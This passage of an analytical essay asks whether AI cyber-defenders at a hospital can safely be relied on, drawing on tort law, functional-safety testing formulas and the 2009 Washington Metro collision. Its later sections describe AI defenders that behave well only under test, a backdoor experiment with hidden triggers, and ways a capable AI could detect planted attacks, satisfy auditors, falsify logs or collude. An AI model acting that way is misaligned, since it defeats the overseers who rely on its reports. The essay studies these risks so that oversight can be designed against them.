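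Intuitions about saving and killing also change with the wording. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were saving 200 people for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the certain option, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

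The claim that a misaligned defender can "at worst fail to protect" may work in the same way. It suggests a comparison with a hospital that never had a defender, but patients at a hospital that has relied on one for years are more likely to compare the failure with the protection they had last week.

### The unlit lighthouse

Common law, which judges in countries such as England and the United States have built up case by case, imposes no general duty to rescue. A stranger who watches someone drown is usually not liable, even if rescue would have been easy. But someone who takes on the job of protecting people can acquire a duty by doing so.

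Justice Frankfurter (1955) explained this rule for the Supreme Court in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States*, a case about a lighthouse. On 1 October 1951 the tug *Navajo* was towing a barge of fertiliser near the mouth of the Mississippi when it ran aground on Chandeleur Island, where the Coast Guard's light had gone out. Seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to the cargo.

The companies blamed a loose connection that a proper inspection could have found. They claimed that a chief petty officer had checked the lighthouse on 7 September without properly examining the outdoor connections, and that nobody had checked it for the next 24 days. They also said the Coast Guard had neither repaired the light nor warned sailors that it was out.

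The Court had to decide whether anyone could sue the government over such a failure. The government argued that it was liable only for the kinds of activity that private people also carry out, which didn't include running lighthouses. The justices ruled against the government by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that anyone who undertakes to warn the public of danger and "thereby induces reliance" must do the job carefully.

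Frankfurter wrote that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take due care to keep it working. If the light went out anyway, the Coast Guard had to take due care to discover this and either repair the light or warn people. The Court didn't decide whether the Coast Guard had been careless, and sent the case back to a lower court.

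Justice Reed and three others dissented. They thought Congress never intended to create this kind of liability, and feared that it might extend to careless firefighting or even to injuries caused while pursuing criminals. Reed also pointed out that the Coast Guard's published list of lights described this one as "unwatched". An AI vendor could similarly point to a line in its terms saying that the product may miss attacks. But sailors couldn't easily arrange a substitute for the light, because the law forbade anyone else to put one up without the Coast Guard's permission.

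The duties Frankfurter listed would also limit the harm in the loss model. Keeping the light working corresponds to keeping the miss rate low. Discovering a failure and warning people limits how long they depend on protection they no longer have. In that model, the hospital lost a year's savings within eleven days of its defender stopping, so an inspection after 24 days would have come too late to prevent that loss.

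### Where the duty ends

Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of American law, gives a general version of this rule. It applies to people who undertake, paid or unpaid, a service they should recognise as necessary to protect someone else or that person's property. If they do it carelessly, they are liable for physical harm when their carelessness increased the risk or when the harm resulted from the other person's reliance on them. Section 324A extends a similar duty to third parties, who could include a hospital's patients.

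Increased risk and reliance are also the two main ways a failed defender can leave people worse off than if they had no defender. If neither applies, a careless protector has left people no worse off and owes them nothing under section 323. The rule therefore contains something like premise 3, but only for people who didn't rely on the protection.

Reliance was also central to a disagreement in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), a case about the US Constitution rather than negligence. Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the county hadn't violated Joshua's constitutional rights. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the state hadn't created the danger and had left Joshua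 no worse off than if it had never acted. He accepted that state negligence law might still impose a duty.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, disagreed about the baseline. Wisconsin had told its citizens and other agencies to report suspected abuse to the social services department. Anyone who had done so would feel they had done their part, so if the department did nothing, nobody else was likely to step in. Hospital staff could feel the same way after forwarding a suspicious message to an AI defender.

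### Software that fails to protect

A hospital whose protective software fails may be able to sue for negligence or breach of contract. But software vendors commonly limit in the contract what they will pay, so the hospital often recovers little. A patient usually has no contract with the vendor.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives injured people another way to seek compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

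The directive addresses two kinds of failure to protect. A manufacturer can be liable if a product becomes unsafe because it lacks a security update the manufacturer could have supplied. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court deciding whether it was defective must consider any failure to do so. A vendor therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its defensive AI failed to prevent the damage but didn't cause it.

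Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for property used solely for professional purposes. A patient injured after an intrusion might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own lost income. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity is also exempt. The directive sets no miss rate above which a defender is defective, so courts will have to decide how much protection buyers could reasonably expect.

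### Blame and loss

The harm a failure causes does not depend on how blameworthy the failure is. If the light on Chandeleur Island had gone out despite careful maintenance and inspection, the Coast Guard would have owed nothing, but the water would have done the same damage to the cargo. The hospital in the loss model likewise loses the same amount whether its defender stops out of malice or because of an unforeseeable fault.

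Courts consider blame when deciding who should pay, and the prospect of paying gives vendors a reason to take care. But people who set an alignment standard are mainly trying to limit the loss before it happens. They also can't treat their own part as an omission. The AI may only allow an intrusion, but the managers acted when they installed it and dismissed the analysts.

The distinction between doing harm and failing to protect might still help in choosing between systems with equal expected losses. Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could divert it onto a track with five others. She thinks the bystander must not divert it, even though the same number would die. If one AI might attack outsiders and another might fail to protect its own users, with the same expected loss, there is a reason to prefer the second. Its users may also have agreed to the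 risk, which the outsiders haven't.

This preference would have to be extremely strong to justify premise 4, the claim that weaker alignment suffices for a defender. When the hospital in the loss model relies on its defender, it can accept only about a 3 per cent chance that the defender is misaligned and does no work. If the managers halved the weight of the extra loss from such a failure because it came from an omission, they could accept about 6 per cent. To accept 50 per cent, they would have to give a loss from neglect about 3 per cent of the weight they give the same loss from an attack. Foot and Quinn thought that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, but their accounts do not imply a discount that large.

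## How can people depend on an AI defender safely?

Engineers who design protective machinery classify a failure to protect as dangerous. Their field is called functional safety, and its main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* explains that, under the standard, a failure is dangerous if it could leave the system unable to do its job. A valve that stays open when the pressure rises has failed dangerously, because the pipe could burst. Safe failures include what Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* calls "spurious operation of the safety function", such as closing the valve when nothing is wrong, which only loses the plant some production.

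The bounded-downside argument presents a failure to protect as the reassuring worst case. To a functional safety engineer, it is the dangerous one.

A needless shutdown is safe only if the equipment is safe when it is off, and some defenders can do harm both by missing an attack and by reacting to a false one. *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI alignment from the think tank CNAS, describes two failures of the Patriot air-defence system. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an incoming missile, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A hospital's defender could also miss an intruder or disconnect infusion pumps that nobody had attacked, so its designers can't make it safe just by making it quicker to react.

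### How often protection is down

A protective system can break without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it most of the time. Engineers therefore test it at intervals and estimate how often it will be down between tests:

*average chance that protection is down = hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2*

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this formula in its *Partial Proof Testing Example*. The formula divides by two because a fault can begin at any point between tests, so the average fault lasts half the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the share of time without protection.

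If a defender has 0.1 hidden failures a year, yearly tests leave it down 5 per cent of the time (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2). Monthly tests cut that to 0.4 per cent. In the loss model, a hospital that relies on a defender would be better off without one if the defender misses more than 5 per cent of attacks. The hospital's defender misses 2 per cent when it is working. With yearly tests, downtime would raise the total to about 7 per cent, which is over that limit, while monthly tests would keep it to about 2.4 per cent.

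HSE warns that the formula suits only systems that people rarely need, because a test is meant to find the fault before an emergency happens. The hospital faces ten attacks a year. If they come at random times, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrives between a hidden failure and the next yearly test. Even with monthly tests, the chance is about one in three. A defender under frequent attack needs checks every day or every hour.

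### What a second defender adds

The hospital could also install a second defender, so that an attack succeeds only if both are down. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide to the standard, gives the formulas for such pairs. If repairs take almost no time, the formula for two identical defenders becomes:

*chance that both are down = ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2*

Here λ is the number of hidden failures per year, T is the number of years between tests, and β is the share of failures that affect both defenders at once. The table uses the same failure rate as before.

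| Protection | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One defender | 5% | 0.4% |
| Two defenders, no shared failures | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| Two defenders, a tenth of failures shared | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Two defenders, half of failures shared | 2.6% | 0.2% |

When a tenth of failures are shared, those failures account for 0.5 percentage points of the 0.8 per cent with yearly tests. With monthly tests they account for nearly all of what is left, because two separate faults are very unlikely to overlap when testing is frequent. In the guide's example, two shut-off valves share a tenth of their failures, and by the guide's figures those shared failures account for about nine-tenths of the chance that both valves are stuck.

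AI defenders could easily share more than a tenth of their failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

Three of the techniques are cheap enough for companies to use widely: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from another AI that follows written rules, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to be aligned during training and work that is as hard to check as it is to do. They think a further condition, in which a model learns to behave well in training but not in unfamiliar situations, could defeat six of the seven techniques. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments.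 But if they are roughly right, two defenders from rival companies may have much the same weaknesses, because both companies probably used the cheap techniques.

Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different conditions. The same is true of defenders. Suppose the hospital's one AI is down 5 per cent of the time. Adding a second AI that shares half its failures would leave the hospital unprotected 2.6 per cent of the time. Adding instead a crude alarm that misses 30 per cent of attacks, for unrelated reasons, would cut the figure to 1.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.3).

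### The train that the system could not detect

The Washington Metro had a test that could have prevented a collision in June 2009, but its technicians didn't know about it. The Metro's automatic controls kept trains apart by sending an electrical signal along each stretch of track. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so when the receiver got no signal, the controls treated that stretch as occupied. A broken wire would also cut off the signal and stop trains needlessly, which is a safe failure.

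According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), track circuit equipment near Fort Totten station produced a stray signal that resembled the real train-detection signal. The receiver picked it up even when a train was on the track, so the controls treated the track as empty. The circuit began failing on 17 June, when a crew replaced a part and had to increase the transmitter's power. Over the next five days it missed almost every train. Most trains coasted to the next stretch of track, where the controls detected them again, and no driver reported a problem.

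On 22 June a slow-moving train stopped entirely within the faulty stretch. The controls then sent the train behind it a command to speed up to 55 miles an hour. Its driver pressed the emergency brake when she saw the stationary train, but too late to avoid a collision. She and eight other people died.

The Metro had a clear warning in 2005, when the controls failed to detect trains ahead of two others near Rosslyn station. The drivers had to stop by hand, one about 50 feet and the other about 20 feet behind the train ahead. Engineers discovered that a circuit could detect a train at either end but miss one in the middle, and they issued a bulletin telling technicians to test the middle as well. After the 2009 crash, investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor, and none of them knew about the bulletin. The maintenance instructions still allowed a single test near one end,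 and a new procedure that included the middle was only a draft.

A crew tested the Fort Totten circuit the day after the fault appeared. A fault that lasts one day does little harm by the formula, but the crew's test couldn't find this one. The NTSB concluded that a test in the middle of the circuit would have revealed it on either day.

Two other checks failed. Engineers had written a program to search past data for trains that had disappeared from the system, and recommended running it every month. Managers said that staff did so, but nobody could produce any records of it. The control room's software raised an alarm whenever a circuit seemed faulty. It produced about 8,000 alarms a week, or nearly 50 an hour, classed them as minor and cleared them automatically.

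### When the defender behaves well only in tests

Repeating a test more often can't remove all the risk, because the test can't find every kind of fault. In an invented example from HSE, a valve gets a full test every four years. Adding a partial test every three months cuts its average chance of failure from 3.2 to 1.5 per cent. Running the partial test every hour would still leave a 1.4 per cent chance, because of the faults it can't detect. In the example from the 61508 Association, a protective system cuts risk by a factor of 717 if its tests find every hidden failure, but by a factor of only 295 if they find between 85 and 98 per cent, depending on the part.

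Tests may find none of the failures that matter in a misaligned defender. Engineers use these formulas for parts that break at random and don't react to being tested. An AI might recognise the test, do the work properly while it lasts, and then go back to neglecting it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that training left a defender with this tendency, that chance is present from the day the hospital installs it, and passing tests doesn't reduce it, however frequent they are. The failures may also come during the worst attacks, but a time average gives every hour equal weight.

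Models have become much better at recognising tests. CNAS reports that on some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent for Sonnet 4. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, described earlier, found a much lower rate for Sonnet 4.5, so the rate depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising the test.

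Safety testing can also miss harmful behavior in a model. CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to behave harmfully only when they encountered a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the harmful behavior remained after further safety training. The researchers trained this behavior into the models deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary training.

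Testing still has some value despite these problems. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave the same way in real use, and CNAS notes that models have so far misbehaved less seriously in real use than in experiments. Many of those experiments used contrived stories, which a model can probably recognise as tests more easily than one more suspicious email among the thousands a hospital receives.

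### Protecting the conditions, and what it costs

The hospital can best detect neglect by planting harmless attacks among real ones without telling the defender. A defender at the break-even point, which misses 5 per cent of attacks, still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row. The hospital would therefore need roughly sixty planted attacks without a miss to be fairly confident that the defender was worth having, and it would take six years to see that many real attacks.

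Planting threats can also discourage neglect. If one threat in five is planted and the defender can't tell which, it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught each time it lets one through. After ten omissions, the chance that it has been caught at least once is 89 per cent. This is a strong deterrent if the defender has to neglect its work repeatedly to do harm, but a weak one if a single omission is enough. The hospital also has to pay skilled people to keep inventing new threats, and its staff will spend time investigating some of them. The defender may recognise a planted threat because it has been made harmless, and a real intruder might be mistaken for a test.

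Outside auditors can look for problems that the developer would prefer not to find. CNAS recommends using several, since one may miss what another finds. It also recommends exercises in which people play a misaligned AI. They get the access the AI would have, such as to email or code, and try to do harm without setting off the safeguards. This tests the safeguards rather than the AI, so it can be useful even if the AI hides its aims perfectly.

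In return, the hospital has to show outsiders its weaknesses, and the developer may have to reveal how it trained the model. Auditors also need the power to make someone act on their findings. The NTSB listed the Metro's outside oversight committee among the contributing causes of the collision because it was ineffective and lacked authority. CNAS warns that buyers can also make matters worse by rejecting any model whose written reasoning shows bad intentions, because this gives developers a reason to train away the visible signs without fixing the problem.

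An alarm that sounds when protection stops shortens the time people spend relying on a defender that isn't working. The Coast Guard had a similar legal duty to discover that its light had gone out and warn sailors. The alarm should run separately from the defender, and a simple rule may be enough. The Metro's program looked for trains that seemed to leave one stretch of track less than three seconds after entering the next, because no train could move that fast. Engineers could tell that a circuit had stopped detecting a train without knowing why. A hospital could check whether each machine's own log shows the scan that the defender reports having done.

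These alarms cost little to install but take a lot of attention to maintain. After the collision, the Metro began running its program twice a day, had engineers review the results, and worked on reducing false alarms. Such an alarm would go off if an AI defender crashed or its developer suddenly withdrew the model, but probably not if the defender did every scan and ignored what it found.

People have to practise without the AI to keep the fallback working. *Making Automation Work*, in Communications of the ACM, describes regular training sessions in which pilots and train operators turn off the automation and work by hand, which helps them keep their skills and stay alert. Such practice causes large losses at a hospital that already depends heavily on its defender. In the loss model, switching the defender off for one day a month would add about 1.3 units of loss a year, more than the 1.2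 it saves. If the hospital had kept its old staff and safeguards, the same practice would add less than 0.1.

The hospital could instead leave the defender running and give its analysts planted attacks to find without the AI's help. They would need these anyway, because a good defender leaves them few real attacks to practice on. The exercises mainly take up working hours, though they still don't teach the analysts how they would cope if everything failed at once.

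Managers can also limit how much they rely on the defender. Suppose the hospital in the model would have to close if it lost more than 10 units in a year. It could stay within that limit, even with its defender down all year, if its fallback let through 40 per cent of attacks rather than 80 and each successful attack did 2.5 units of damage rather than 5 (10 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 10). The defender would then be worth having even if it missed almost 20 per cent of attacks. To achieve this, the hospital would employ more analysts and connect fewer machines, giving up some of the benefits that made the defender attractive.

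Managers may prefer to retire safeguards slowly, checking the defender's record before each step. This works for faults that show up in time, but not against a defender that behaves well until enough people depend on it, because it would pass every check and the managers would keep retiring safeguards. A fixed limit on the possible loss still protects the hospital in that case. It also helps if managers first retire the safeguards that staff could restore within days.

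Defenders with different origins are less likely to all fail together. CNAS suggests that agencies using AI for sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can help check another. If the hospital does this, it pays for two licences, deals with false alarms from both products and gives a second AI access to its network. If the second product is much worse than the first, attackers may be able to turn it against the hospital. The crude alarm in the earlier example avoids some of these problems because it needs very little access.

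### If the defender is far more capable than its testers

Many of these measures assume that people can devise a test the defender won't recognise, or can tell good work from bad. Both assumptions become doubtful if the defender is far more capable than the people overseeing it. Dung and Mai note that people can't usefully rate a statement if they can't tell whether it is true. Some researchers hope to solve this by having two AIs argue in front of a human judge, but Dung and Mai suspect that even this fails at some level of capability, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans.

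Such a defender could probably tell which threats were planted and satisfy an auditor. A second AI would help only if it were nearly as capable and didn't cooperate with the first. CNAS likewise considers one model a reliable check on another only if it is competitive and independent. The defender might also falsify the logs that set off the alarm, unless they came from a system it couldn't alter.

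The fallback and the limit on exposure don't depend on understanding the defender, so they would still help. But attackers might have equally capable AI, and human analysts might then stop none of their attacks. In the loss model, a hospital without a defender would then lose 10 units a year. A hospital whose defender had failed after years of reliance would lose 50, entirely because each successful attack would do five times as much damage. Practice would no longer close that gap. Keeping exposure low still would, for example by leaving infusion pumps off the network so that attackers can't use it to stop them.
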